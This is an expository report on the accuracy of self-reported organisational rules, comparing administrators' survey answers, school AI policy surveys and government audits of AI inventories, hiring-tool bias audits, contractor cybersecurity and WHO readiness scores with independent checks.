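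The existence of a written rule should be the easiest thing to report, since the document does not change from day to day. Benjamin and colleagues' results support this. Directors' answers about whether their centre had a written policy matched a review of its documents 88% of the time for nutrition and 91% for physical activity, with weighted kappas of 0.76 and 0.79. The directors completed the questionnaire after observers had visited and examined the centre's paperwork, which made agreement more likely.

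At ten elementary schools in Iowa, staff responsible for health and wellness, mostly nurses and food service staff, answered 35 questions, and an observer then checked their answers over a full day. Agreement averaged 77.1%, and was highest, at 92.0%, for questions about the school's wellness policy and lowest for questions about food. But only schools with an official policy on file could take part, so the 92.0% doesn't show whether staff at a school without a policy would admit that.

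The Californian administrators did far worse, with only one of 28 questions about water policies and practices having a kappa above 0.60. Hecht and colleagues checked the answers with school district officials and against the district's written wellness policy. The questions covered topics such as testing water outlets for contaminants and flushing them after disuse, so a school administrator was often describing rules the district had written and work its maintenance department did. Near-uniform answers in a small sample also lowered some of the kappas.

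A director may also know that a policy exists and be wrong about its contents. Ward and colleagues asked directors, topic by topic, whether their centre had a written policy. For physical activity, directors reported written policies on an average of about 8.1 topics, but the documents covered only 4.6. For nutrition the figures were 7.5 and 6.7, a difference that could be due to chance. In both areas, directors' counts correlated only weakly with the documents (0.27), so the centres that claimed the most policies often did not have the most.

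This suggests that survey answers about AI should be trusted less when the question is more detailed. An official's "yes" to "Do you have a written AI policy?" deserves more trust than the same official's "yes" when asked whether the policy covers specific topics, such as data protection, procurement and human review. Researchers can check both answers by asking for the document, which costs much less than a visit.

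### Who in the organisation would know

Health care research provides evidence from more respondents per institution. In *Measuring Practice Systems for Chronic Illness Care*, Scholle, Pawlson and colleagues (2008) surveyed 32 lead physicians and 241 other doctors and nurses in 11 medical groups in Minnesota. They asked which systems, such as patient registries, clinician reminders and performance reports, the groups used to care for patients with chronic illnesses. Two experienced nurses then audited each group and counted a system as present only if they could see evidence that it existed and was usable.

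Lead physicians agreed with the auditors 96.7% of the time on whether the group had a formal process for improving quality, 71.2% on clinical information systems and 40.9% on care management, meaning organised services for chronically ill patients that involve several clinicians and continue between visits. Because all 11 groups had a quality improvement process, the 96.7% agreement shows only that nearly all the physicians knew about it, not how physicians in a group without one would have answered.

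All 11 groups also had access to care management, yet only 35.5% of lead physicians reported it. Under-reporting was more common than over-reporting in this study, though not on every item. No group systematically monitored when patients were due to renew their medication, but about 29% of lead physicians apparently believed theirs did.

Respondents were more accurate about systems they used themselves. Lead physicians did better than other staff on software that helps doctors choose medicines, while other staff did better on electronic scheduling. Across all the systems, lead physicians were more accurate, but usually by only a few percentage points, and no single respondent was a good source on everything.

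Sometimes no single answer was true of the whole group. The auditors found electronic functions that worked at some sites and were missing at others, and individual doctors who had set up their own reminder systems. Some of the wording was also unclear. "Laboratory order entry" could mean that doctors entered orders on a computer or that their staff did it for them, and many respondents seemed not to recognise "systematic monitoring". Questions about AI can also lack a single true answer, since a hospital may require human review of AI output in radiology but have no rule at all in its billing office.

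### When one answer is the expected one

The Minnesota doctors had nothing to gain from claiming a system they lacked. Scholle and colleagues warn that this would change if money or public standing depended on the answers, and conclude that nobody should use such self-reports for performance pay or public reporting without further documentation. They considered routine audits too intrusive and expensive, and suggested detailed documentation backed by a few random visits.

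Administrators may overreport compliance when the law requires it. Federal law requires American schools in the national lunch programme to provide free drinking water where pupils eat. Hecht and colleagues cite a comparison in Massachusetts in which 98% of food service directors reported free water in the cafeteria, while observers found it in 48% of the same schools. At least 96% of the schools where observers found no water had therefore reported providing it (50 of the 52 percentage points). Directors and observers may have disagreed about whether a fountain in the corridor counts, but such cases are unlikely to account for half of all schools. Researchers still rely on answers of this kind. *Drinking Water Availability in Public Schools* uses surveys that school nurses completed in four New Jersey districts, and acknowledges that its figures may be too high because of such overreporting.

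Administrators may report having a rule because they believe it is required. Hecht and colleagues suspect that the wording of their policy questions led respondents to think that schools ought to have the policies mentioned. One question was about testing all drinking-water outlets for contaminants, which the law required only of the very few Californian schools with their own water system. Similarly, asking whether a hospital has "an AI ethics committee" could suggest that every proper hospital has one.

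The law is unlikely to explain all such errors, since the Australian principals were just as wrong about screens as about fried food. Legal or social expectations seem to affect the direction of errors more than their number. Most errors favoured the institution when one answer was plainly the right one, but administrators often claimed too little when no particular answer was expected. They undercounted fountains, failed to report care management and, in Australia, reported everyday access to sports equipment in 60% of schools when trainees reported it in 93%.

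Managers also tend to overrate their own results. In *The validity of subjective performance measures*, Meier, Winter and colleagues (2015) compared school managers' ratings of their schools' performance with archival records in Texas and Denmark. In both places, managers systematically overestimated performance, and their ratings were only weakly related to the records. They also did not adjust their ratings for their schools' resources and constraints.

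The same study also identifies common source bias, which arises when the same person reports both of the things being compared. An optimistic manager will rate both the school's management and its results highly, while a pessimistic one will rate both low. Across many schools, good management will then appear to produce good results even if the two are unrelated. A survey that asks the same official whether the organisation has an AI policy and whether staff use AI responsibly has this problem, and could make policies appear to work when they do not.

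### Which answers about AI to expect to be accurate

The school, child care and clinic comparisons were small, with 7 to 69 institutions checked in each, and many of the institutions had volunteered. The error rates cannot be applied to AI, but the kinds of question that administrators answered well are similar enough across studies to be a useful guide. Administrators answered well when the subject was visible and did not change from day to day, when they dealt with it personally, and when no law or official programme made one answer embarrassing.

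Few questions about AI meet all of these conditions. One that comes close is whether a school district's network blocks a particular chatbot. The setting stays in place and anyone at a school computer can test it, although the official should probably pass the question to the IT department. It is nearly as easy to answer whether the school board has approved a written policy. It is harder to answer whether the policy forbids entering pupils' names, because the official has to remember its contents or look them up.

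Officials' answers about whether teachers obey that prohibition are hard to trust. Teachers type their prompts alone, what they type changes daily, officials are rarely present, and "yes" is obviously the answer a responsible district should give. If teachers in one district in ten regularly broke the rule and every official said teachers obeyed it, a validation study would report 90% agreement and an adjusted kappa of 0.80.

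## Surveys that ask different people about the same AI rules

Researchers can check an official's answer by asking someone else, which is cheaper than sending an observer into every school. In the winter of 2025–26, three surveys of American schools asked people at different levels of the school system about AI rules. The closer respondents were to the classroom, the fewer rules they reported.

CoSN, a professional association for school technology leaders, found in its survey *U.S. State of EdTech 2026* (2026) that 79% of 607 districts had AI guidelines, up from 57% a year earlier. In *AI Diffusion Gaps*, Campos and Singleton (2026) surveyed 1,254 principals and found that 58% had no written policy on generative AI. Ash and Senseman report in *Most Teachers Receive No Formal Guidance on AI Use* that, in a Gallup survey of 2,069 public school teachers, 18% had received formal guidance on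 using AI in their work, 48% had received only informal guidance and 34% had received none.

| | CoSN | Campos and Singleton | Ash and Senseman |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respondents | 607 district technology leaders | 1,254 principals | 2,069 teachers |
| Dates | January–March 2026 | December 2025–February 2026 | February–March 2026 |
| Type of school | 93% public districts | Public, charter and private | Public only |
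| Recruitment | Email and a public link | Email to 73,239 schools | Nationally representative panel |
| What counted as a rule | Any AI guidelines, including changes to older policies | A written policy specifically on generative AI | Formal guidance on any of ten work tasks |
| Share reporting one | 79% | At most 42% | 18% |

With samples of this size, chance could account for only a few of the 61 percentage points between technology leaders and teachers. But the surveys also differed in what they asked, what they counted and who replied, so the gap alone doesn't show that leaders exaggerate or that most AI rules never reach teachers.

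### What counted as a rule

CoSN gave respondents a list of policies that might cover AI. Of the districts surveyed, 56% had an acceptable use policy that covered generative AI, 46% had an academic integrity policy that did, 38% had a new policy specific to AI, 34% had a data privacy policy that covered it, and 19% had a policy on adopting teaching materials and technology that did. 21% ticked "No guidelines for Gen AI", and the 79% appears to be everyone else, so it would include a district that had only added one sentence about chatbots to its plagiarism rules. CoSN describes the 79% as having "guidelines" in its key findings but "AI policies" in its summary. A reader of the summary could therefore think that 79% of districts had AI-specific policies, about twice the 38% that reported one.

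Campos and Singleton asked a narrower question, whether the school had a written policy specifically addressing generative AI. Principals could choose a district policy, a school policy, a draft or no policy. It is unclear whether the 58% counted as having no policy includes schools with drafts, so at most 42% had a policy in force. A California principal described this kind of intermediate stage to Education Week (2025), saying her district was "on our way to having a full-blown policy".

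The closest figure in the CoSN survey is the 38% with a new AI-specific policy, and by that comparison principals and technology leaders hardly differ. However, some principals may have counted an AI section in the district's acceptable use policy as "specifically addressing" AI. If so, CoSN's 56% or more would be the better comparison.

When a survey offers more than two answers, subtracting the share who said "no" doesn't give the share who said "yes". Chicago Booth Review's *AI Inequity Is Developing in Schools* (2026), an article about the principals' survey, states that a third of schools had used federal pandemic funds to buy AI. The paper reports that 67% had not and only about 13% had. Principals could also answer "not sure", and the article's figure seems to include those who did.

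A school without a written AI policy may still have rules. In the same survey, 48% of principals chose the answer that their school actively encouraged pupils to use AI for learning "with clear rules", but at most 42% had a written policy in force. If the principals answered accurately, at least 6% of schools had clear rules but no written policy in force. Some principals may not have answered accurately, because the other options were "discouraged but not banned" and "prohibited", and none of the three fitted a school that allowed AI but had set no rules.

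The teachers answered a different question again, which was about guidance on ten tasks in their own work, such as preparing lessons, grading and tutoring. Formal guidance meant written policies or official guidance, and informal guidance meant conversations or shared norms. Ash and Senseman report that fewer than one teacher in ten had formal guidance on any particular task, and 58% had no guidance of any kind on grading and feedback.

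Many school AI rules are about pupils. Campos and Singleton found that AI policies, where they exist, almost always cover academic honesty and plagiarism. If a district's only AI rule forbids pupils to hand in essays written by a chatbot, its technology leader would report having AI guidelines, and a teacher there would report having no formal guidance on using AI to grade. Both answers would be correct, but they would still contribute to the 61-point gap.

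The gap is much smaller when the definitions are more alike. If informal guidance is counted, 66% of teachers received some, 13 points below CoSN's 79%. The teachers' 18% is 20 points below the 38% of districts that had a new AI-specific policy. Neither comparison is exact, because CoSN's list consisted mostly of formal policies and an AI-specific policy may not cover teachers' own work.

### When the rule was in force

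The principals completed the survey between December 2025 and February 2026. Campos and Singleton describe policies "currently" in place in their text, but label their chart of policy status "as of June 2025". This difference in dates could change the result by several percentage points. If CoSN's figure rose steadily from 57% to 79% between the winters of 2025 and 2026, it would have been about 65% in June 2025.

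Earlier surveys by RAND, an American research organisation, also show how quickly answers about AI rules go out of date. Kaufman, Woo and colleagues report in *Uneven Adoption of Artificial Intelligence Tools Among U.S. Teachers and Principals* that 18% of 3,631 public school principals said in spring 2024 that their school or district had provided any policy or guidance on AI. The figure was 13% in the poorest schools and 25% in the least poor. A year later, 45% of principals told RAND that their school or district had a policy on AI use, according to eSchool News' *AI use is on the rise, but is guidance keeping pace?* (2026). The later question sounds stricter, so looser wording is unlikely to explain the increase.

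### Districts, schools and teachers

The percentage of districts with an AI rule can differ widely from the percentage of teachers who work under one. If nine districts have ten teachers each and no rule, and a tenth has 910 teachers and a rule, only 10% of the districts have a rule, but 91% of the teachers work under one. In the CoSN survey, 69% of the districts had fewer than 6,000 pupils, and each counted as much as a district with 150,000.

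Adjusting for district size might well widen the gap. Campos and Singleton scored schools on an index of "AI integration" that combined written policy with six other measures, including training and teachers' use of AI. Schools in larger districts tended to score higher, though the estimate was imprecise. If larger districts are more likely to have AI rules, the share of teachers who work in a district with rules would be higher than CoSN's 79%, and so further from 18%.

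Questions about AI use show the same effect. Ninety percent of principals said teachers at their school were using AI by June 2025, whereas the RAND surveys described by eSchool News found that 53% of core-subject teachers used it. Both figures can be right, because a principal can truthfully answer "yes" even if only a few teachers use AI.

Private schools explain little of the gap between the principals' survey and CoSN's. They make up about 15% of the principals' sample after weighting, and they scored well below traditional public schools on the integration index. But even if no private school had a written AI policy, the share among the remaining schools would be 49% (42 / 85), still 30 points below CoSN's figure. Private schools also can't explain why teachers reported fewer rules than principals, since the teachers all worked in public schools.

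### Who replied, and who did not

CoSN emailed its questionnaire to technology leaders and also let people respond through a public link. It kept one answer per district, from the most senior technology leader who replied. It quotes a margin of error of 4%, which is correct for a random sample of 607. But respondents chose whether to take part, and leaders who had recently finished an AI policy may have been keener to answer. The margin does not account for any such bias. CoSN mentions no weighting in its account of its method to correct for differences between the districts that replied and those that did not.

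Campos and Singleton contacted 73,239 schools, and 1.7% responded. To weight the results, they estimated each school's probability of responding from characteristics such as poverty, neighbourhood income, racial composition and whether it was private, then gave more weight to the kinds of school that had responded less often. After weighting, the respondents closely resembled all the schools contacted on these characteristics. This corrects for differences that appear in official data, but not for principals' interest in AI, which no official dataset records.

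A modest difference in interest could distort the results considerably. Let s be the share of respondents who report a policy, and k the response rate of principals with a policy divided by that of principals without one. Then:

true share = s / (s + k(1 − s))

If 42% of responding principals reported a policy, but principals with a policy were twice as likely to respond as those without (2.6% against 1.3%, for example), only 27% of all schools would have one. If they were half as likely to respond, the true share would be 59%. Either could happen even in a sample that matched the country perfectly on income and race.

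To look for bias of this kind, the researchers randomly assigned principals to be offered no guaranteed payment, $5, $10 or $20. The response rate was 1.31% without a guaranteed payment, about 1.77% at $5 and about 1.92% at the higher amounts. Because assignment was random, the groups should have been alike at the start, and the extra respondents in the paid groups were presumably people who would have ignored an unpaid request. If keen and reluctant principals gave different answers, the results should change as the payment rises.

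Campos and Singleton applied this test to the differences in the integration index between poorer and better-off schools, between charter and traditional public schools, and between private and public schools. All three differences were stable across the payment groups, and the researchers could not reject the hypothesis that each was equal in every group. This is good evidence that the differences do not simply reflect who volunteered, and few surveys of AI rules include such a test. The evidence is weaker for charter schools, because only 87 took part and they were divided among the payment groups.

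The 58% could be wrong even though the differences between school types are stable. If principals with AI policies were more likely to respond in every type of school, the survey could overstate how common policies are and still get those differences roughly right. The researchers could check this by comparing the overall percentage across the payment groups. Even then, about 98% of the principals offered $10 or $20 did not respond, and they may differ from those the money persuaded.

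The payments also cannot reveal false answers. A principal who wrongly believes that the district has an AI policy will report one whether paid nothing or $20. If such mistakes are equally common among keen and reluctant principals, every payment group will give the same wrong result. The researchers can use random payments to study who responds, but they would need the policies themselves to check whether the answers are true.

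### Rules that do not reach staff

Some of the gap between leaders and teachers may exist because districts adopt rules and teachers never hear of them. Suppose that c is the share of teachers whose district has a formal rule on staff use of AI, and r is the share of those teachers who know that they have received it. Leaving aside teachers who report guidance that does not exist:

c × r = 18%

If the guidelines in all of CoSN's 79% of districts covered teachers' own work, and teachers were spread evenly across districts, 23% of the teachers with a rule would know about it. If only the 38% of districts with a new AI-specific policy had such a rule, 47% would know. If only 18% of teachers had a rule, all of them would know. The surveys don't measure how many teachers have a rule or how many of those know about it, so the share of all teachers who have a rule but don't know about it could be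 anywhere from zero to 61%.

The RAND surveys of spring 2025 provide a closer comparison. According to eSchool News, 45% of principals reported an AI policy, and 34% of teachers reported a policy on academic integrity and AI. The teachers' question was narrower, but this probably made little difference if nearly all AI policies cover academic honesty, as the principals in Campos and Singleton's survey reported. If the whole 11-point difference came from teachers not knowing about existing policies, about a quarter of the teachers covered by a policy were unaware of it.

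A loss of one quarter would reduce CoSN's 79% to about 60%. On this rough estimate, rules that fail to reach teachers account for about 20 points of the 61-point gap, and differences in questions, dates and samples account for the other 40. The true loss could be larger, since teachers may hear more about rules for pupils, which they have to enforce, than about rules for their own grading. It could also be smaller, because some of the RAND principals may have been wrong about having a policy.

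Teachers may also receive a rule and not understand it. In a December 2024 survey reported by Education Week, 60% of 990 educators disagreed that their district had made its AI policies clear, though some of them presumably worked in districts without any. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* states that half of middle and high schools have AI policies and that only 6% of teachers say the policies are clear. Most teachers who received guidance on a given task told Gallup that the guidance neither encouraged nor discouraged using AI. Some of those teachers might reasonably say that they have no rule.

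Students' answers are harder to reconcile with those of principals. *More Students Use AI for Homework* (Schwartz and Diliberti, 2026) presents RAND's survey of young people. K-12 Dive reports that only about one in three middle and high school students said their school had a schoolwide rule on using AI for homework, and that 9% of middle schoolers and 7% of high schoolers said their school permitted it. Yet 48% of principals said their school actively encouraged using AI for learning, including homework help, with clear rules.

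Some of this difference can be explained without assuming that the principals were wrong. Their figure includes elementary schools, and a pupil whose teachers each set their own rules may not think of that as permission from the school. But the question to principals was about the stance "communicated to students", and students are the best judges of what they have been told. At least some principals were probably describing a message that had not reached their students.

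### What disagreement and agreement can prove

The leaders CoSN surveyed and the teachers Gallup surveyed came from separate samples and answered different questions, so the figures do not prove that anyone was wrong. If they had come from the same districts and answered the same question, at least 61% of the pairs would have contained a false answer, because when two people disagree on a yes-or-no question about the same institution at the same time, one of them is wrong.

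Even a true disagreement does not show who is mistaken. A technology leader is more likely to know whether the district has adopted a policy, and a teacher may have deleted the email announcing it. But a teacher asked whether she has received guidance is describing her own experience, not answering for the district as a key informant. If she says no, that is good evidence that she does not know the rule, though poor evidence that the rule does not exist.

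When two people answer a question of judgement differently, both may be sincere and well informed. *Perceptions of School Leadership* (Tosh and Doss, 2020) found that principals and teachers saw their school's leadership differently, and called for more research into the causes. Staff in the HIV clinics that Marsden and colleagues studied also disagreed widely. Asking several people in the same institution at least reveals such disagreement, which researchers would miss if they surveyed only one official per institution.

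The rate at which two informants agree sets an upper limit on their average accuracy, but informants who often agree can still be mostly wrong. Suppose a principal and a teacher in each of 100 schools answer the same yes-or-no question about AI rules, and they agree in 90 schools. In the ten schools where they disagree, exactly one of them is wrong, so their average accuracy cannot be above 95%. In the other 90, both may be right or both may be wrong, so their average accuracy could in theory be as low as 5%.

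Informants often share the same mistake, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if their errors were independent. If a principal learned about a policy from the district's newsletter and a teacher learned about it from the principal, both answers depend on the newsletter. If the newsletter announced a policy that the board never adopted, they will agree and both be wrong. Two teachers who each looked for the policy on the district's website would be better evidence, because their errors would be more independent.

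Similar totals are even weaker evidence, because two groups can report policies at similar rates while disagreeing about which districts have them. The surveys found that 42% of principals may have had a written policy and 38% of districts had a new AI-specific one. Suppose one principal and one technology leader in each of 100 districts were asked, and 42 principals and 38 technology leaders reported a policy. If no district had two "yes" answers, they could disagree about as many as 80 districts.

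Checking policy documents would settle much of this. Campos and Singleton studied school rules on mobile phones by collecting handbooks, codes of conduct and board policies from public sources instead of asking principals. Coders then checked the results against the original sources. They found a phone policy for 95.9% of traditional public schools and 57.0% of private schools, although some private schools may have policies that they do not publish. Britten (2026), in *Study*, takes a similar approach to AI, classifying districts' policies from public documents rather than officials' reports.

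Researchers could distinguish a missing rule from one that staff do not know about by collecting AI policies and interviewing staff about them. They could choose 100 districts at random, obtain each district's AI policy, and ask the technology leader, a principal and several teachers whether it covers, for example, the use of AI in grading. Comparing their answers with the policy would show who was right. If the policy did cover grading, the share of teachers who said so would measure how widely teachers knew about the rule.

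## Audits of organisations that had vouched for themselves

Government auditors can usually ask for internal records and question the officials who prepared an answer, which few survey researchers can do. They also tend to publish the organisation's reply. In some of the most informative audits of AI rules, an auditor checks the lists of AI uses that a government has ordered its agencies to compile.

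### What federal agencies reported about their own AI

A December 2020 executive order required US federal agencies to inventory their AI uses, excluding classified work and research. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, then reviewed 23 civilian agencies. According to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023), 20 of them submitted inventories, listing 1,241 current and planned uses, and the other three said they had no AI uses. The auditors compared the inventories with the official instructions, ran electronic tests for obvious errors and obtained written answers from officials. They found gaps or errors in 15 of the 20 inventories.

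| Problem | Agencies | Entries affected |
|---|---|---|
| Required information missing | 13 | 346 did not give the stage of development |
| Stage of development not among the permitted answers | 9 | 151 |
| Research projects that agencies should have left out | 9 | 277 |
| Systems that were not AI | 2 | 15 at the State Department alone |
| Duplicate names | 4 | 8 matched in both name and summary |

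The stage of development shows whether an agency is using a system or only planning to. Agencies marked 228 entries as in use and left the stage blank for 346 others. Even if every answer was accurate, the number in use could be anywhere from 228 to 574, so the inventories do not show how much AI the government was using.

The five agencies with complete inventories listed only 19 uses between them, while NASA alone listed 390. A short list is easier to fill in correctly, but it may also be short because the agency overlooked some uses. Checking the listed entries could not reveal missing ones.

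Officials gave mostly mundane reasons for the errors. The US Agency for International Development blamed a staff oversight for the research projects on its list. The State Department said it had included research projects because it expected them to come into use. The Department of Veterans Affairs had entered "FDA approved" as a stage of development because, it said, none of the permitted answers fitted and the form had no "other" option. Ten of the 15 agencies agreed to correct their inventories, NASA partly agreed, and four took no position.

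Agencies that agreed with the recommendations did not always correct the problems. On its page tracking the recommendations, GAO lists all 15 as open, although its notes on them date from 2024. Homeland Security and Veterans Affairs had each submitted a newer inventory, but GAO found that both still lacked required information. The Environmental Protection Agency said it had updated its inventory but did not supply it for review. In February 2026, GAO found that Homeland Security's latest inventory contained the required information, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Required Information in DHS AI Inventory; Oversight Questions Remain* (2026). The entries still gave little detail about how well the department's immigration enforcement tools performed.

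### Uses that nobody had listed

The Small Business Administration (SBA) was one of the three agencies that reported no AI in the 2023 review, but its answer was wrong. GAO's *AI in Small Business Contracting* (May 2026) describes a machine learning model that the SBA adopted in 2021 to prevent fraud in its pandemic loan programmes. Officials said that from 2021 to 2023 the agency had believed it had nothing to report, because it had not asked about AI outside the office of its chief information officer.

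In 2024 the SBA introduced a form for reporting AI use anywhere in the agency, and its internal list had 21 uses at various stages. Some of these may have started after 2023, so the earlier inventory did not necessarily miss all of them. The SBA did not publish the list as required, and officials could not explain why, because the responsible staff had left and nobody had documented the decisions. It published its first inventory in March 2026, with seven uses, and accepted GAO's recommendation to establish reporting procedures. *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (Bracken, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the agency's inspector general called for an AI governance board and better classification of high-impact uses.

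An official's "no" is much stronger evidence that the organisation has no written AI rule than that nobody there uses AI, because any department might have bought or built a tool without telling the official.

Auditors found similar omissions at the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the federal tax authority, whose inventory of AI uses grew from 10 in August 2022 to 126 in June 2025. They tested the quality of the entries and looked for missing ones by reading documents and interviewing the officials responsible. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 62 entries had at least one quality problem and that more than a quarter of the uses had no stated benefit to the agency.

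The entries missing from the inventory included AI that an outside company, ID.me, used to verify taxpayers' identities, and several contracted tools that criminal investigators used to gather information online. IRS policy required staff to report all AI, but did not explicitly mention contractors or law enforcement. Officials responsible for the missing tools knew about the reporting process but did not realise it applied to them, and those responsible for ID.me did not know the company was using AI. The criminal investigators also said they might have left tools out to keep them secret from people outside law enforcement.

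The IRS agreed with all eight recommendations, began adding two ID.me entries and planned to add seven uses from criminal investigations. However, it disputed how the auditors counted uses. One entry covered both a tool that translated computer code and a chatbot that answered questions about the code. GAO counted these as two uses because they worked independently, while IRS officials counted them as one because they served the same workflow.

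An inventory's size can therefore change even when an agency's use of AI does not. At least 43 of the IRS's AI uses had started before its first inventory in August 2022 but did not appear on its internal list until 2023 or later. Federal guidance also changed, requiring agencies to list every regression model, however simple, in 2023 but not in 2024. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports that the uses listed by 11 agencies rose from 571 in 2023 to 1,110 in 2024. Some of that rise may come from agencies finding AI they already had.

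New York City has relied on a similar system. In August 2026, the news outlet City & State (2026) reported that the State Comptroller, who audits state and local government, had criticised the city for relying on its agencies to report their own AI tools. A city spokesperson replied that the latest annual report had documented a record number of tools. That does not show that the list is complete, because the IRS's list was also at a record length when auditors found tools missing from it.

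### When the organisation decides whether the rule applies

Federal agencies had to report their AI, even if some officials misunderstood what that included. Under New York City Council's *Local Law No. 144 of 2021* (2021), many employers can lawfully disclose nothing about theirs. The law concerns automated tools that help employers decide whom to hire or promote, and the city began enforcing it in July 2023. An employer using a covered tool must have an independent auditor test it for bias every year, post a summary of the results and notify candidates.

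The law covers a tool only if it will "substantially assist or replace" human discretion. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) explains that the city's rules limit this to employers that rely on the tool's output alone, give it more weight than any other criterion, or use it to overrule a conclusion reached by other means. Each employer decides for itself whether its use of a tool meets this test and does not have to publish the decision.

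Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, had 155 student investigators check 391 employers. The students found bias audits posted by 18 employers (4.6%) and notices to candidates posted by 13 (3.3%). An employer with no posted audit could have been in any of these positions:

- It used no automated hiring tool.
- It used one but gave it too little weight for the law to apply.
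- It used a tool that the law covered but had decided, honestly or not, that the law did not apply.
- It had commissioned an audit and kept the results to itself.
- It knew that the law applied and had done nothing.

An employer that has not posted an audit may be acting lawfully or breaking the law, a problem Wright and colleagues call "null compliance". Of the 391 employers, 18 posted audits, but that count does not show how widely the law was obeyed. If 5% of the employers used covered tools, the 18 would be about 92% of those required to post audits. If half did, the 18 would be about 9%.

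Whether the law covers a company depends on how its recruiters use the tool, so a more thorough search of websites would not settle the question. A company's written policy may describe the tool's score as one factor among many, which would put the company outside the law. But if a recruiter with 900 applications opens only the 50 with the highest scores, the law would apply. To find out, an investigator would have to watch recruiters work or examine which applications they opened.

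The same discretion makes the posted audits hard to interpret. Auditors calculate an impact ratio, the rate at which a tool selects one group divided by the rate for the group it selects most often. A ratio below 0.8 is a common warning sign of discrimination. Nearly all the audits Wright and colleagues found reported ratios above 0.8. The tools may have been fair, or employers with worse results may have decided the law did not apply to them.

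The city could reduce the ambiguity by requiring every employer that uses any automated hiring tool to file a short statement, including its reasons if it considers the tool exempt. Some employers would file false statements, but investigators would then have a specific claim to check.

### An audit of the city's enforcement

In December 2025 the State Comptroller published an audit of how the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had enforced the hiring law between July 2023 and June 2025. The department had reviewed the bias audits posted by 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential problems, according to DLA Piper. *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* lists problems with the quality of the bias audits, the auditors' independence, data and methods, and how companies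 had posted the results. If all 17 were real breaches, the department had caught at most about 6% of them.

The department otherwise relied mainly on complaints and received very few. The Comptroller's staff tested the city's 311 helpline by calling to complain about hiring tools. The helpline misrouted 75% of the calls, so they never reached the department, and one caller was told to complain to the employer. Applicants are also unlikely to complain about a tool they have not been told about, so an employer that ignores the law entirely may attract fewer complaints than one that follows it imperfectly.

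The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that it relied on complaints because its resources were limited. But the helpline lost most test complaints and the review missed most of the potential problems, so they could not have produced much evidence of non-compliance, however common it was.

The department accepted ten of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised better handling of complaints, closer review of bias audits and, where appropriate, interviews and demonstrations of the tools. It declined to research why complaints were so rare or to set up a process for finding violations without them. It also declined to investigate fully the 17 potential violations that the Comptroller had identified, though Timko and Schmidt note that it may look into some. The number of real breaches among them may therefore never be known.

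### Defence contractors and their cybersecurity

Self-attestation is an organisation's formal statement, made without an outside check, that it complies with a standard. The US Defense Department long relied on it to protect sensitive but unclassified information held by contractors. A company that accepted a contract with the relevant clause committed itself to a federal cybersecurity standard with 110 requirements.

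In 2018 the Secretary of Defense asked the DoD Office of Inspector General to check whether contractors were meeting the standard, which led to its *Audit of Protection of DoD Controlled Unclassified Information on Contractor-Owned Networks* (2019). Contractors had reported 248 cyber incidents between March 2015 and June 2018, according to *DoD OIG Releases Report on Audit of Contractor CUI Controls* (2019), a summary by the defence industry association NDIA. The auditors selected 26 contractors with contracts worth at least $1 million, but only nine had contracts that the auditors could evaluate.

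The auditors found that contractors did not consistently apply the standard. Crowell & Moring's *Uncontrolled Information* (2019) lists common failings in multifactor authentication, strong passwords, management of known vulnerabilities and use of removable media such as USB drives. A company can check most of these basic controls on its own network in an afternoon. The trade publication Inside Defense reported that the military services and defence agencies had no process for verifying that companies used the required controls.

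The department responded by asking for more detailed self-reports. From late 2020, companies seeking new contracts had to score themselves against the standard, starting at 110 points and deducting one, three or five for most unmet requirements. Under its rules, the department assigns "low" confidence to these self-assigned scores and higher confidence to scores produced by government assessors. In a 2022 audit, the DoD Office of Inspector General warned that the new rule did not apply to existing contracts, including those it had just reviewed, so problems there could remain undetected.

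In November 2025, the department began to write the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification into contracts. The scheme keeps some self-attestation and concentrates costly outside checks where a false statement would do the most harm. Companies with less sensitive information still assess themselves each year, while many of those with more sensitive information need an assessment by an accredited outside firm or the government. Senior company officials must also affirm continuing compliance every year.

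A false statement can also have legal consequences. By November 2023 the DoD inspector general had assisted five Justice Department investigations into suspected cyber fraud, according to the legal news service JD Supra. Its report *Common Cybersecurity Weaknesses Related to the Protection of DoD Controlled Unclassified Information* (2023) draws on audits and such investigations. The report is useful evidence of what goes wrong, but not of how often, because investigators choose companies they already have reason to suspect.

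### Countries that score their own readiness for epidemics

Under the International Health Regulations, governments must report to the World Health Organization (WHO) every year on their ability to detect and respond to health emergencies. They score themselves in areas such as laboratories, disease surveillance and emergency planning. In 2014 a WHO review committee recommended that countries stop relying on self-evaluation alone. In 2016 WHO introduced the Joint External Evaluation, in which a team of outside experts also assesses the country.

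A country first scores itself on the evaluation's scale, from 1 (no capacity) to 5 (sustainable capacity). The outside team then visits for about a week, discusses the evidence with officials, inspects some sites and agrees final scores with the officials. Comparing the initial and final scores should show how far the team changed the country's self-assessment.

This comparison of countries' own scores with those of WHO teams is weaker than the one between Australian principals and trainee teachers, because the trainees did not know what the principals had answered. The WHO teams see the country's own scores and negotiate the final ones with the officials who did the self-assessment. The two sets of scores are therefore likely to be closer than independent judgements would be, so close agreement does not prove that the self-assessment was accurate.

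Comparing the annual self-reports with the external scores avoids some of this dependence but creates other problems. The two use different indicators and are often done in different years, so a country may score 4 on one and 3 on the other without exaggerating. External evaluation is also voluntary. Governments that invite a team may be unusually open about their weaknesses, or may hope that a documented weakness will attract foreign aid. The hope of aid would encourage a country to score itself too low, much as fear of liability may lead a hospital to claim too little.

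### Few organisations, one moment and mostly paper

Auditors can't learn much about thousands of defence contractors by checking nine. Even if they had chosen the nine at random and all had met the standard, up to about 28% of contractors could have been failing it, because at that failure rate a random sample of nine would contain no failures about one time in 20 (0.72⁹ ≈ 0.05). The failures that auditors did find are stronger evidence, because a few are enough to disprove a claim that every contractor complies.

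Auditors also tend to examine organisations that are easy to find. The New York review covered 32 companies that publications by Cornell University and the American Civil Liberties Union had identified as having posted bias audits. An employer that used a covered tool and posted nothing was breaking the law, but it could not appear in that sample. GAO left the Defense Department out of its 2023 review because it had recently reported on AI there. According to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, published in October 2026, that department had reported 378 AI uses by February 2026, nearly as many as NASA's 390 in the earlier review.

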